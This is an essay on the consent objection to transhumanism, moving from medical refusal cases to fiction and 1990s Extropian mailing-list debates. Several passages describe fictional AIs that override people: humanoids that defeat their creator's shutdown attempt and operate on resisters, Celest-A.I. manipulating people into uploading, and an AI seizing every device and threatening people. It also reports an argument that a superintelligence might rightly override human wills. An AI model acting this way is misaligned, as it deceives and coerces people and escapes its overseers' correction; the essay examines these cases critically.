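# The consent objection to transhumanism and the singularity

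## What the objection says and what consent means

Transhumanism is the view that people should be able to use technology to go far beyond present human limits, such as ageing or the capacity of the brain. More, in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, repeats a 1990 definition of its aim, which is to carry the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form and human limitations". *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) sets out the movement's common aims, including overcoming ageing. The board of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation, adopted a later version in March 2009.

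Uploading is one of the most radical changes that transhumanists discuss. Bostrom (1998) described it in a draft FAQ on transhumanism as the hypothetical transfer of a mind from a biological brain to a computer. A machine would scan the structure of the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and a computer would then carry out the same computations. The word "transfer" implies that the person moves to the computer, but a sceptic would say that the computer runs a copy while the original person stays behind or dies.

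The singularity is a predicted period in which machines become more intelligent than people and the world then changes too fast for people to foresee or steer. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence to transform the world and want to bring this about well. A person can be a transhumanist without being a singularitarian. The difference matters for consent because a clinic that sells better memory can treat one willing customer at a time, whereas a superhuman intelligence would change the conditions of life for everybody, including people who wanted nothing to do with it.

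Critics object that transhumanism and the singularity would override the wishes of people who do not want them. They often cite the Borg of Star Trek, who force people into their collective, as Wilcox and Furches note in a critical essay on transhumanism. The objection depends on an idea of consent, which philosophers and courts have worked out in most detail in medicine.

### A refusal in the emergency room

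On 30 June 1979 an ambulance brought Georgette Malette, aged 57, to a hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario. A head-on collision with a truck had killed her husband and left her unconscious and bleeding heavily. In her purse a nurse found a card in French, signed by Malette but not dated or witnessed. It identified her as one of Jehovah's Witnesses, asked that she receive no blood "under any circumstances", and named several substitutes she would accept. David Shulman, the doctor on duty, knew what the card said. When her blood pressure dropped sharply, he gave her blood anyway, and he continued after her daughter arrived and signed a document forbidding it. Malette recovered very well and sued him.

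In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000 for battery, the legal wrong of touching people without their permission. The trial judge had rejected Malette's negligence claim, finding that Shulman had acted competently and from good motives, and that the transfusions might well have saved Malette's life. The appeal court also held that without the card, Shulman could lawfully have given the same blood. In an emergency, a doctor may treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that a reasonable person would want help, unless something suggests that this patient would not. The card removed that assumption. Malette's medical need and the benefit to her were the same with or without it, but her earlier refusal was enough to make the transfusions a battery.

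A refusal is an expressed "no". People nobody has asked, or who cannot answer, have neither consented nor refused. In *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case*, Lillehammer imagines students taking books from his shelf, either without asking him or after he has insisted that the books are not for borrowing. Consent is absent in both cases, but he thinks there is clearly an ethical difference between them.

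Shulman doubted the card because he did not know whether Malette had left her faith, whether family or friends had pressed her to sign, whether she had understood the risks, or whether she would have changed her mind on hearing that she might die. The court replied that he had no evidence for any of these possibilities, so he had to follow the card's instructions.

The European Court of Human Rights set somewhat stricter conditions for refusal in a more recent ruling, *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024). Another Witness had recorded her refusal of blood in writing several times, but her doctors wrongly told a judge that she had refused all treatment, and only orally. The judge authorised whatever would save her, and the hospital gave her red blood cells during surgery. The European Court found unanimously that Spain had violated her right to respect for private life. But it held that in an emergency,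 a refusal of life-saving treatment must be free, clear, specific, current and known to the staff. If real doubt remains after reasonable efforts to settle these points, the duty to protect life prevails.

Since then, the requirement that a refusal be current has become somewhat more important in practice. *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*, which Jehovah's Witnesses announced on 18 September 2026, leaves decisions about red cells, white cells, plasma and platelets to each believer's conscience, although the religious refusal of whole blood stands. Doctors can therefore no longer infer from membership alone whether a patient would refuse red cells. The change does not undermine the Ontario court's ruling, because the court was protecting Malette's own decision and not her church's doctrine.

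### What makes consent valid, and what it does

Consent is a competent, informed and voluntary agreement that makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists the same three conditions and reports that many philosophers think consent works a kind of moral "magic", turning a surgeon's cut from an assault into a treatment. A patient who has agreed many times may still change her mind, which makes the intervention impermissible from then on. Someone who had signed up for uploading could presumably also withdraw just before the procedure.

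Competence is the ability to make the particular decision. Lillehammer summarises the test used in the United Kingdom, under which people have capacity if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. For consent to be informed, the person must know the main risks and alternatives, although philosophers disagree about whether the doctor need only disclose them or the patient must also understand them. Voluntariness rules out coercion, which most philosophers define roughly as a threat to make people seriously worse off unless they agree. It is less clear whether consent is voluntary when nobody makes a threat but every alternative is bad, as when a poor patient can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial.

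These conditions apply more strictly to a "yes" than to a "no". Suppose a competent patient refuses a safe and useful operation because she has misunderstood a medical fact, and there is no time to correct her. Her decision is not informed, but current practice still forbids the staff to restrain her and operate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a "no" to an intervention in the body often stands even when the patient could not have given a valid "yes". Some philosophers disagree and would allow forced care when the refusal does not express what the patient rationally wants. In Malette's case, the trial judge said that a refusal need not be informed, but the appeal judges found it unnecessary to decide the general question.

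The asymmetry matters for uploading. Some experiences may be impossible to understand in advance because they change what a person knows or values, and life as a computer program is a strong candidate. If so, the volunteer's consent is doubtful, but the objector's refusal is much less doubtful because it did not depend on full understanding.

The simplest reason to respect a patient's refusal of a beneficial intervention is that patients usually know their own interests best, so asking them protects their welfare. But this does not explain why doctors must respect a refusal that plainly damages the patient's health, and it would mean that a reliably beneficial transformation needed no one's agreement. Other accounts appeal to people's authority over their own lives, ownership of their bodies, freedom from another's arbitrary control, or sense of personal integrity. Each has problems. The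 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether an account based on integrity would condemn using a magic wand to cure an unwilling patient without cutting the skin. A superhuman intelligence that could improve people painlessly would raise the same question, and the answer depends on which account is right. On most of them, including those based on authority over one's own life and freedom from arbitrary control, it is hard to see how the absence of pain or a wound would excuse acting without consent.

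Shulman's conduct was also paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* uses a slightly wider definition, which includes acting on people who have made no choice either way, and distinguishes several versions. A soft paternalist interferes only to find out whether someone is acting knowingly and voluntarily. In John Stuart Mill's example, one may stop a man who is about to cross a damaged bridge, but must let him go on if he knows about the damage. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Paternalists also differ over which mistakes justify interference. Weak paternalists act only on mistakes of fact, so they will restrain a man who jumps from a window because he believes he will float. Strong paternalists will also restrain one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous.

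Refusals of uploading are hard to sort this way. In *what about transhumans and beyond*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong, one writer reports not wanting to die and distrusting any procedure that looks like copying a person and deleting the original. If the upload is the same person, this refusal rests on an error, and a weak paternalist might feel free to set it aside. But two people can agree about every physical detail of the scan and still disagree about who wakes up in the computer. It is not obvious that either is wrong about a fact in the way the man at the window is.

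### The objection in three premises

With these terms in place, the objection runs as follows.

1. Some people refuse the transformation.
2. The transformation would reach them anyway.
3. To change people against their refusal wrongs them, unless something special justifies it.

It follows that the transformation would wrong those people, unless something special justifies it.

Premise 1 needs little evidence because a single refusal makes it true. The number of people who refuse, and how firmly they do so, affects only how great the wrong is. Premise 2 is a prediction that will be true of only some technologies. Premise 3 is the moral premise, and it generalises from cases like Malette's. It needs its exception because no court treats refusal as absolute. The Ontario judges accepted that a state may sometimes make citizens undergo medical procedures to remove a threat to public health, and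 different rules apply to patients who lack capacity. A defender of transformation can therefore argue that some further consideration outweighs or replaces the missing consent.

The argument as stated is ambiguous because "the transformation" can refer to quite different things. Premise 2 is most plausible for changes to the shared world, which nobody escapes, while premise 3 is most plausible for operations on a person's body. The objection succeeds only if both premises are true of the same change, so assessing it requires identifying what a given person is refusing.

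### Three things a person may refuse

When a person refuses a change to his or her own body or mind, consent applies directly, and the medical cases carry over with little adjustment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even philosophers who doubt much of the doctrine of informed consent tend to accept that when an intervention is risky, invasive, high in impact and bound up with contested values, and a patient of sound mind explicitly refuses it, only the most dire consequences of respecting the refusal would justify imposing it. Forced uploading has all these features. Many transhumanists would agree, since they claim a right to morphological freedom, the freedom to change one's own body and mind or to leave them unchanged. The essay *Morphological Freedom* derives the right to modify one's body from the rights to freedom and to one's own body, and those rights would seem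 to protect a person who declines just as well.

Other people object to a change in the world that would leave them no way to live as before, even if nobody operates on them. If every employer, school and hospital in a town came to assume that people carry a brain implant, residents could decline the implant but could not keep their old way of life. The case for requiring each person's consent is much weaker here. Changes to traffic rules affect deaths and injuries on a large scale, but hardly anyone thinks they require the agreement of every citizen, since one person could then stop any reform.

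Still, the comparison with traffic rules may be too easy, because a driver under new rules goes on living much the same life. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin explained the special status of the body by comparing it with a house. He could move out of a house if the architect ignored his wishes, but "I cannot move from my body." People cannot move out of the world either, and a change that closes off every alternative resembles an intrusion on the body in that respect. Majority agreement is the usual substitute for individual consent, but A. John Simmons argues in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998) that a majority's authority over individuals seems to depend on their own prior consent to its rule. So a refusal of this kind probably gives a person a claim to be heard and to keep some tolerable way of living, which is much weaker than Malette's power to forbid.

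Finally, a person may refuse the replacement of humanity by something else. An essay in The New Atlantis surveys predictions about "mind children", artificial descendants who might one day fill the universe with intelligence, and finds it hard to say why human beings as we know them would survive among them. Such a successor, meaning a different being that takes humanity's place, could arrive by killing people, which would plainly violate each victim's refusal. If people instead had fewer and fewer children while machines took over, nobody would be assaulted, and the person would be refusing a future that comes after their own death.

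In this last case, it is doubtful that anyone could give consent. One person's agreement covers only that person. Simmons holds that our forebears could not have been authorised to consent for us, and by the same reasoning the present generation, even if unanimous, cannot agree to end humanity on behalf of later ones. Nor is replacement paternalism, because a plan to remove human beings for the sake of better minds is not meant to benefit the people it removes. Its defenders must appeal to the value of what comes afterwards.

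### Four replies

Defenders of these futures have four main replies. Two of them, called "approval replies" here, appeal to approval that a person has not given when the change happens.

- Nobody will force anyone. Each person will be free to take up the new technologies or leave them alone, so premise 2 is false.
- A wiser person would agree. This reply offers hypothetical consent, the agreement that people would give if they were better informed or thought more clearly, as the special justification for which premise 3 leaves room.
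- Those who undergo the change will approve of it. Here the justification is subsequent consent, which comes only after the act.
- No one has a veto over how the world changes. On this view premise 3 holds for a person's own body and mind, but does not extend to the world that people share.

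## Stories of forced transformation, from With Folded Hands to the Borg

Nobody has yet uploaded a human being, so people who argue about forced transformation have few real cases and often use stories instead. A writer can give a transformation almost every advantage, remove one of the conditions that make consent valid, and leave readers to judge the result. Writers of the best-known stories remove different conditions, and some concede much more than others to the defenders of transformation.

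### Protection at the price of liberty

In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (*Astounding Science-Fiction*, 1947), the main character, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town until far better robots, the humanoids, arrive from another planet. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm".

A humanoid brings Underhill a document that would hand all his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its services. He replies that he would rather run his own business. "You have no choice, really," the humanoid tells him, and invites him to consult his lawyer and sign when he is ready. It says every home in the city will get a humanoid on free trial, and it expects most people will then be glad to sign. Nobody threatens Underhill with violence, but one of his salesmen quits because a humanoid has told him he need not work any more, a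 customer returns her android, and the bank stops lending to him because his new competitor is so strong.

The humanoids keep the outward forms of consent, including a contract, legal advice and a trial period, but make sure that refusing has no effect. Underhill's case is clearer than that of the poor patient who joins a risky trial, because the humanoids who want his signature have themselves removed his alternatives.

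Later in the story the humanoids forbid anything dangerous and operate on the brains of people who resist. Sledge, the inventor who built them, tries to shut them down and fails. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, they tell him after treatment that a brain tumour had made him believe he was their creator, and he is now content. In a 1991 interview Williamson traced the story's mood to his early childhood on an isolated ranch in Mexico, where he felt overprotected by people he loved and so could not hate.

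Until the surgery, the story is a flawed test of whether benefits can make up for missing consent. Sledge reports that the humanoids made people miserable, so a reader could condemn them simply for doing their job badly. After the operation, that complaint no longer applies to Sledge himself, who is healthier, safe and happy, and approves of his treatment. Anyone who still thinks the humanoids wronged him must hold that welfare and later consent are not enough, at least when the surgeon produced that consent.

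### The Borg

Star Trek introduced the Borg in 1989. They are cyborgs, part organism and part machine, who share a single mind, the Collective, and seek perfection by absorbing other species and their technology. *The Totalitarianism of the Borg* (Gibson, 2022) quotes an exchange in which the starship captain Jean-Luc Picard tells them that his culture is based on freedom and self-determination, and they answer that both are "irrelevant".

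Shulman, the doctor in the Malette case, doubted whether his patient's card expressed her real wishes, whereas the Borg understand Picard's refusal and give it no weight. This makes them a vivid but rather easy example of premise 3, since few defenders of transhumanism would say that refusals count for nothing. The Borg are also not clearly paternalists, because they tell Picard that they wish to improve themselves.

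Gibson's comparison with totalitarian states is more useful here. It draws on the philosopher Alan Haworth, who distinguishes control that limits what people can do from control that dominates their wills. The Borg exercise both kinds of control. A drone, an assimilated member of the Collective, has no independent will and so cannot object, which makes its apparent contentment very poor evidence that assimilation was good for it.

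### Seven of Nine

*The Gift*, an episode of *Star Trek: Voyager* first aired on 10 September 1997, is much harder to judge. Seven of Nine was born Annika Hansen, a human whom the Borg assimilated as a child, along with her parents. The ship's captain, Kathryn Janeway, has cut Seven off from the Collective, and Seven's immune system has started to reject her implants. When the ship's doctor revives her, she immediately demands to go back. Janeway refuses to risk her ship in Borg space but promises to help Seven become an individual again, and the doctor sedates Seven.

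The Doctor tells Janeway that he would have to honour a patient's refusal of treatment even if the patient's life were in danger. Janeway replies that Seven is no ordinary patient, and that until she accepts being human, "someone has to make the decisions for her". The Doctor operates, and when Seven wakes she tells them they should have let her die. She agrees to help the engineers for a while, but when she finds a communications relay she tries to signal the Borg, and Janeway locks her in the brig. Seven explains that she sincerely wanted to help but felt compelled when she saw the relay.

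In the brig, Janeway argues that Seven lost the capacity for rational choice when the Borg assimilated her, and that she will choose for Seven until she is convinced Seven has regained it. Seven asks whether she may rejoin the Collective once she is an individual. Janeway avoids answering, according to TV Tropes, a fan-written guide to storytelling. Seven then accuses Janeway of hypocrisy for imprisoning her in the name of humanity while denying her "your most cherished human right: to choose our own fate", as quoted in *The Gift* on Headhunter's Holosuite Wiki.

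Tyrrell, writing for the medical humanities site Synapsis, argues that Janeway violated Seven's right to informed consent. Nobody had given Janeway power of attorney, and nobody had found Seven unfit to make medical decisions. The American Medical Association allows doctors to start emergency treatment when neither the patient nor a surrogate is available, but they must then seek consent for further treatment as soon as they can. Tyrrell also draws on Alison Kafer, a disability theorist who criticises the assumption that everyone wants a future without disability. On this reading, Janeway treats being Borg as a disability and assumes that Seven would want a cure.

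The procedural point is convincing. The comparison with disability is weaker, since Seven's former way of life partly consisted of assimilating other people. The emergency rule perhaps justifies the first operation, because Seven was in danger of dying and nobody had asked her about surgery, although she had demanded to return to the Collective. Once she was awake and objecting, the case for further treatment depended on whether she had the capacity to decide for herself.

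It is uncertain whether Seven passes the British test that Lillehammer summarises. She understands her options, remembers them and states her choice clearly, and she knows life in the Collective far better than Janeway does. But she may not be able to weigh the alternatives, given her reaction to the relay and that she has never lived as an adult individual. A listener commenting on Mission Log, a Star Trek podcast, defends Janeway as the guardian of someone whose ability to reason stopped developing at the age of eight. That would justify temporary control, but a guardian's authority ends when the ward recovers, and Janeway will not say that she would then let Seven leave. If Janeway accepts only a wish to stay as proof of recovery, she will treat any refusal as invalid.

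The same problem arises in real hospitals. *Janeway's dilemma* (2018), a Barrel Blog post, applies the episode to coercive treatment for eating disorders, where staff may believe the illness has produced a patient's refusal. The post cites a 2017 United Nations report that treats informed consent as a core element of the right to health.

A patient can forbid an operation but has no right to a dangerous journey at other people's risk, so Janeway could decline to turn back without wronging Seven. She needs a further justification for removing Seven's implants, and for keeping her on board when she would rather take her chances alone. The critic Keith DeCandido, in Reactor's *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch* (2020), thinks Janeway had little choice but still calls what she did "a horrific assault". Ex Astris Scientia's *Star Trek Voyager (VOY) Season 4 Reviews* contrasts her decision with the earlier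 Star Trek episode *Suddenly Human*, in which Picard returns a human boy to the alien who raised him.

Seven does eventually approve. At the end of *The Gift* she only promises not to assimilate the crew, which DeCandido reads as resignation. In a later story she meets the Borg Queen and chooses Voyager over the Collective, according to Theme Ontology's *Dark Frontier*. In the sixth season she offers hypothetical consent on behalf of other former drones, telling the Doctor that they "would choose freedom, no matter how fleeting", as quoted in Ex Astris Scientia's *Star Trek Voyager (VOY) Season 6 Guest Reviews*.

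### How the Borg could use Janeway's argument

With Seven's later approval added, the case for Janeway is roughly this.

1. Seven's upbringing has shaped her so thoroughly that her refusal is not a free choice.
2. Until she can choose freely, someone who understands her real interests should choose for her.
3. Once she has changed, she will be glad of it.

The Borg could make the same case for assimilating Janeway. Her upbringing among individuals has shaped her refusal, and she has never lived in the Collective, so she cannot compare the two. Gibson quotes Seven telling the crew that they are erratic and disorganised, and lack "harmony, cohesion, greatness". The Borg could treat those flaws as evidence that the crew's judgement is impaired. After assimilation, Janeway would presumably approve. If the three steps were enough to justify freeing Seven, they would also justify assimilating everyone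 else.

The Companion's *Seven of None* tries to avoid this result by attacking the Borg's goal. It argues that perfection must be an unchanging state, whereas happiness depends on overcoming challenges and growing. This seems to miss the point about consent, because it would leave no objection to people who forced a healthier kind of growth on others. The article's more relevant argument is that the Borg could not accept their own rule if a greater collective applied it to them. But Janeway has trouble with that test too, because she would hardly let the Borg decide whether she was rational enough to refuse.

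A more promising difference is what the changed person can do afterwards. Seven argues with Janeway, disobeys her and later gets a real opportunity to return to the Borg, while a drone can do none of this. Her approval is therefore better evidence than a drone's that the change was good for her, though this leaves open whether later approval can ever justify the original act. The Borg also took Annika's individuality when she was a child, so Janeway can claim to be undoing an earlier wrong. Neither difference shows that Seven lacked capacity when she refused, which was the reason Janeway gave.

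### Can anyone defend the Borg?

In *We, Borg*, Sandberg discusses group minds as one possible future for humanity. He uses the word "borganism" for an organisation whose formerly separate members have merged their wills into one collective mind. The degree of merging may depend on how much information passes between members. Speech and body language carry perhaps 10 to 100 bits per second. Sandberg thinks a deep connection would probably need about ten billion, which is roughly what the nerve fibres joining the two halves of a brain could carry. With weaker links, members might keep much of their individuality and leave when they liked.

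Members could join a borganism willingly, be forced into it, or be created by it as parts of itself. Sandberg thinks unwilling members would probably be disturbing and more trouble than they were worth, unless the group wiped and standardised their minds as the Borg do. He notes that an extreme individualist might think it ethical to break up a borganism to "free" its members, which is close to what Janeway does with Seven.

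This does separate group minds from coercion. A commenter on the technology blog The Frailest Thing made the same point, writing that the Borg would be good guys if they took only volunteers. The consent objection gives no reason to forbid such a group. But Sandberg's case against forced membership is mostly practical, and it would disappear if wiping minds became easy. Voluntary joining also leaves problems of consent. A deep connection may be permanent, so members could not withdraw, and Sandberg expects that the group's goals might drift away from those that led people to join. Members whom the group creates would never have had a choice.

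The philosopher David Gunkel argues that people are already Borg, for three reasons that John Danaher sets out in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. First, many people have technology in their bodies. By one estimate, 10 per cent of Americans have devices such as prosthetics, and Gunkel would also count immunisation, because it reprograms the immune system. Second, people extend their minds into devices such as smartphones. Third, the boundaries that once separated humans from animals and machines have become hard to draw. If Gunkel is right, becoming a cyborg need not be a threat, and may even be welcome to those who think the category of the "human" has often served to exclude people.

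Danaher broadly accepts that people are becoming cyborgs, but replies that the Borg are threatening because they undermine individualism, not because they are cyborgs. Individualism is the view that values and rights belong to distinct selves. His example of a cyborg who is still an individual with rights is Leslie Baugh, who lost both arms in an industrial accident and now has two robotic ones linked to his nervous system.

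Neither Gunkel nor Danaher quite answers the point about consent. Gunkel's argument shows at most that people live with some of the same kinds of technology as the Borg, and a person who chose a pacemaker has not agreed to join a collective. Immunisation is his best example on this point because states sometimes require it, but they usually justify the requirement by the danger to other people. Danaher comes closer, since self-determination is one of the values he associates with individualism, but losing one's self is different from having no choice. Someone might freely join a group mind and lose their sense of self in it, and a surgeon might force robotic arms on a patient whose sense of self survived.

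Some defenders of new technologies argue only that the technologies can't be stopped, not that they are good or that anyone has agreed to them. L. M. Sacasas, who wrote The Frailest Thing, named this attitude the "Borg complex", after the Borg's announcement that resistance is futile. Its symptoms include dismissing cautious people as Luddites and predicting a bleak future for anyone who declines. One of Sacasas's examples is Phil Libin's firm prediction that in as little as three years he would look at the world only through glasses that added information to it.

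Sacasas concedes that such predictions may come true, and objects mainly that they discourage thought and let people escape responsibility for what they are helping to bring about. Predicting a transformation also doesn't establish that people consent to it. If the transformation will reach everybody, premise 2 of the objection is true, and the need for a justification is more pressing. Sandberg ends his essay with "Resistance is futile", but claims only that some group will eventually build a borganism. He notes that solitary animals and single-celled organisms remain the norm in nature, so group minds need not displace everyone else.

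### Benevolent minds that do not ask, or ask too well

Later writers made the transforming power kinder than the Borg. In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel Roger Williams put online in 2002, a programmer builds a computer that must not let human beings come to harm. It learns to rearrange matter at will and first cures people who are dying. Soon it has rebuilt the universe so that nobody can die permanently and people can have almost anything they want. Caroline, a very old woman it saved from her deathbed, hates the new world and repeatedly arranges violent deaths for herself, but the computer restores her each time.

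At first the computer presumes that people want help, as the emergency rule in the Malette judgment allows. That presumption is reasonable for a dying stranger, but much less so for billions of healthy people, most of whom were awake and could have been asked. In Williams's story, people also cannot refuse to go on living, because the computer must prevent all harm.

*Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is partly about who may consent on behalf of others. A human spaceship meets two alien species. One eats its own young. The other, the more advanced Super Happy People, wants to remove human suffering by altering human minds. The Super Happy People offer a compromise in which each species takes on something from the others. They would acquire art and humour, for example, while humans would lose pain and start eating infants that are not yet conscious.

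Unlike the Borg, the Super Happy People accept the kind of change that they ask of others. They also argue that human adults may value their own pain, but their children suffer without having agreed to it. The ship's leader, Akon, accepts the offer for all of humanity, although nobody has given him that authority. In one ending, humanity undergoes the change. In the other, a crew member stuns Akon, and the crew blow up a star to cut the route to Earth, destroying a colony of 15 billion people, many of whom cannot escape. The colonists had not agreed to die to preserve human nature, just as the rest of humanity had not agreed to lose pain. Yudkowsky says in the preface to *Three Worlds Collide* that he wrote it to illustrate points about the nature of morality. Some readers did not think the change was bad enough to justify so many deaths.

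In *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), by a writer who uses the name Iceman, the AI needs people's consent to upload them. A games company builds Celest-A.I. to run a My Little Pony game and to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies", and the AI concludes that uploading people is the best way to do this. According to the story's blurb on the book site Shortform, everything will be "completely consensual". But the AI understands psychology well enough to arrange events so that almost anyone would agree, however reluctant, as TV Tropes notes. In one scene, according to the site's *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal* page, it lets a man die without medical aid while it tries to persuade him to upload.

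Coercion usually requires a threat, so the AI does not obviously coerce this man. It did not cause his injuries, and it offers him a way to survive. But it controls nearly everything that bears on his decision and wants one particular answer. The story therefore challenges the first reply to the consent objection, that nobody will be forced. Even if a record showed that every person said yes, we would need to know who had arranged the choice to judge whether the consent was valid. *MLP: Immanetizing The Equestrian* found readers about evenly split between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a horrifying dystopia.

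In *I Did This Without Your Knowledge* (joec, 2026), a teenager wakes to a message from an AI that has taken control of every connected device on Earth without asking. It tells him that it can make anyone unconscious, admits that this is a threat, and offers him well-paid work that he may decline without penalty. He is better informed than Underhill was, but he can refuse only the job and has no say in who runs the planet.

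### What a story can establish

A story can show that a general principle has an unacceptable result. The principle that people may be changed whenever they will be better off and will approve afterwards permits the operation on Sledge. A reader who condemns the operation must give up the principle or add a condition, perhaps that the operation must not itself produce the approval. The example counts even though humanoids do not exist, because the principle was supposed to cover every case. A defender of the principle can still accept the result and say that Sledge was not wronged, so the argument is only as strong as the reader's judgement that he was.

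Whether a real proposal resembles one of these stories is a question of fact. Williams chose to make his computer all-powerful and to let nobody leave, and Iceman chose to make Celest-A.I. able to persuade almost anyone. A critic who compares a clinic offering memory implants to the Borg still has to show that the clinic's customers could not refuse or leave.

It is also hard to tell which feature of a story causes the horror. Dinello (2016), in *The Borg as Contagious Collectivist Techno‐Totalitarian Transhumanists*, lists anxieties that the Borg arouse, including militarism, genocide, cruelty, collectivism and physical monstrousness. Most of these would be disturbing even if the Borg took only volunteers. Dinello also argues that transhumanists and the Borg share the premise that thoughts and memories are patterns that a machine could copy or control. Sorting cases by whether the person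 agreed and whether the self survived makes the problem easier to see.

| | The person agreed | The person did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| **The self survives** | Someone chooses robotic arms | The humanoids supervise Underhill |
| **The self dissolves** | A volunteer joins Sandberg's group mind | The Borg assimilate a captive |

The Borg combine coercion with loss of self, so horror at them cannot show whether viewers are reacting to one or the other. The same problem arises in the television series *Pluribus*, in which a virus joins all but thirteen people into a peaceful shared mind, according to Plough's *An Alternative to the Hive Mind*. Salomons (2026), in *hive minds*, interpreted the series as being about algorithms that erase individuality, a worry that would remain even if everyone had agreed to join.

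*The Gift* comes closer to separating coercion from a bad outcome, because Janeway gives Seven her individuality back and DeCandido still sees an assault. But the producers also made Seven's new condition look more attractive than her old one by replacing her implants almost at once with blond hair and a tight silver suit, a change DeCandido criticises for undermining her development.

Shock is an unreliable sign that a future is bad, since a future that repels someone might still be one that its inhabitants have good reason to like. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky describes inventing a future by adding ideas that were arguably good but offended him, without deliberately making anything worse. He found the result better than his serious proposals.

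A story also can't provide evidence about whether people changed by force would later approve. Seven is glad that Janeway overruled her because the show's writers wrote her that way, and they could as easily have had her resent it for life. The Borg still remained a convenient shorthand for improvement by force, and transhumanists themselves used the comparison in a 1998 mailing-list argument about uploading people who had refused.

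## The argument over uploading people against their will, 1997 to 2002

The Extropians were a transhumanist group with libertarian politics, and their mailing list was an early forum for arguments about people who would refuse to be transformed. They took their name from "extropy", which *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) defines as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. In threads from August 1997, December 1998 and April 2002, members argued about whether anyone could rightly preserve, upload or even replace people without their agreement. The posts were quick emails, and some of the writers later changed their positions, so the date of each post matters.

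### Freedom or death

The first dispute began with cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Brent Allsop, who grew up as a Mormon, had described warning friends and relatives about what they would lose by not signing up. On 7 August 1997 a member called den Otter replied that persuasion was not enough. Den Otter would freeze unwilling relatives anyway, because "Reason overrides free choice", and compared most people to children who needed protection from themselves. Den Otter appealed to the consent they would give later, saying they would be thankful, "and if not, they can still kill themselves".

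The next day, Michael Butler questioned that solution with a story he had once written. In it, a team in the far future revives the novelist Ayn Rand without having consulted her. She kills herself as soon as she understands what has happened, and does so again every time they revive her. The freedom to leave does little good if the rescuers treat every departure as another emergency. Butler accepted that people may have to set self-government aside in "lifeboat scenarios", but thought it risky to declare one.

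Allsop took a middle position, comparing cryonics to paramedics at an accident, who try to save everybody unless a person specifically declines. This is almost the rule the Ontario court had applied to Georgette Malette seven years earlier.

In another post Allsop was less firm, suggesting that force might be acceptable if someone knew absolutely what was right for another person, as a mother does when she keeps a toddler out of a busy street. Eric Watt Forste found it revealing that the example needed a parent and a small child, and doubted that one adult could ever know this about another. Even if some people did know better than we do what is good for us, Forste argued, we would still have to decide which of them to trust. Forste concluded that nobody should force cryonic suspension on an adult of sound mind who had clearly refused it.

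Allsop also asked what to do about a 17-year-old son who had consistently said he did not want to be preserved. Hal Finney said he would coerce a child of 10 but probably only try to persuade a man of 30, and he called 17 "a gray area". Finney's answer depends on age, which an observer can establish without knowing what the son has decided.

Yudkowsky joined the argument on 11 August, after den Otter had asked rhetorically whether kidnapping or murder was the worse crime. Yudkowsky replied that he had come to value free will above human life. In his view, death merely ends a mind, and he reserved the word "evil" for perverting one. He found forced cryonics ambiguous because the person is already dead when the freezing starts and can choose suicide after being revived. He gave different answers about uploading for human beings and for the superhuman minds he called Powers.

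Yudkowsky argued that no human being may upload another by force. People are fallible and have developed rules of mutual respect to protect against human nature. Someone who feels certain that a refusal is mistaken could be deluded, so people must respect each other's choices, "Even the fatal ones." But a Power might never be wrong, in which case it would know that the refusal was a mistake. It could also predict everything a person would do and would not need to bargain for cooperation. Yudkowsky therefore thought Powers might be able to override human wills ethically, although he could not say whether they would.

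Yudkowsky's argument defends consent firmly against other people but very weakly against a superintelligence. His two reasons for respecting a refusal, human error and the need to cooperate, do not apply when the other party is infallible and all-powerful. The Malette judgment rested instead on the principle that the decision belonged to the patient. If refusals count for that reason, it does not matter whether whoever overrides them is always right.

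Lee Daniel Crocker offered a reason of this second kind on 12 August. Crocker argued that a person's identity lies in their goals, values and intentions, and inferred that freedom matters more than biological life, which is only a means to it. Crocker did not apply this argument to Powers, but it seems to count against them too. On this view, a Power that uploads someone against their settled intention preserves their memories but overrides what made those memories theirs.

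Later in the month the list discussed people who might be left out of a transformation. In a post on 29 August, Sandberg quoted a question, apparently his own, about which singularity members wanted. In one version, a small "nano-elite" empowered by nanotechnology transcends and leaves everyone else behind. In another, everybody merges into a single being, and in a third, many new kinds of beings appear. Forrest Bishop joked that the elite would be fine so long as he was in it. Sandberg suspected that most members secretly felt the same, and admitted that he, though an egalitarian, would not mind belonging to a ruling elite. Both men preferred the third version.

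Sandberg wrote of a *ruling* elite, and the people who stay behind have not agreed to be ruled by it. An elite that simply left would not override anyone's refusal. Those who wanted to follow and could not would have a complaint about fairness rather than consent.

### Ignorance about morality, and the Borg path

The thread *Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?* began with a harsher possibility, that a superintelligence might absorb or kill everyone. Yudkowsky wanted to create one anyway. On 2 December 1998 he explained that he did not trust the goals built into human beings, including survival, because they served evolution's purposes rather than people's own. He wanted a goal that came from logic alone.

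1. Begin without assuming that any particular goal has value.
2. Either nothing has value or something does. If nothing does, no choice matters, so we can act as though something does.
3. Moral questions have real answers that do not depend on anyone's opinion.
4. Nobody knows what those answers are.
5. A superintelligence is the best means of finding them, and would probably act on what it found.

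It follows that we should create a superintelligence, whatever it then decides to do. Yudkowsky was not sure of the third premise. When Finney asked whether objective morality existed, Yudkowsky answered that the only honest reply was "I don't know". He kept the premise because, if it were false, nobody could show he was wrong to act on it.

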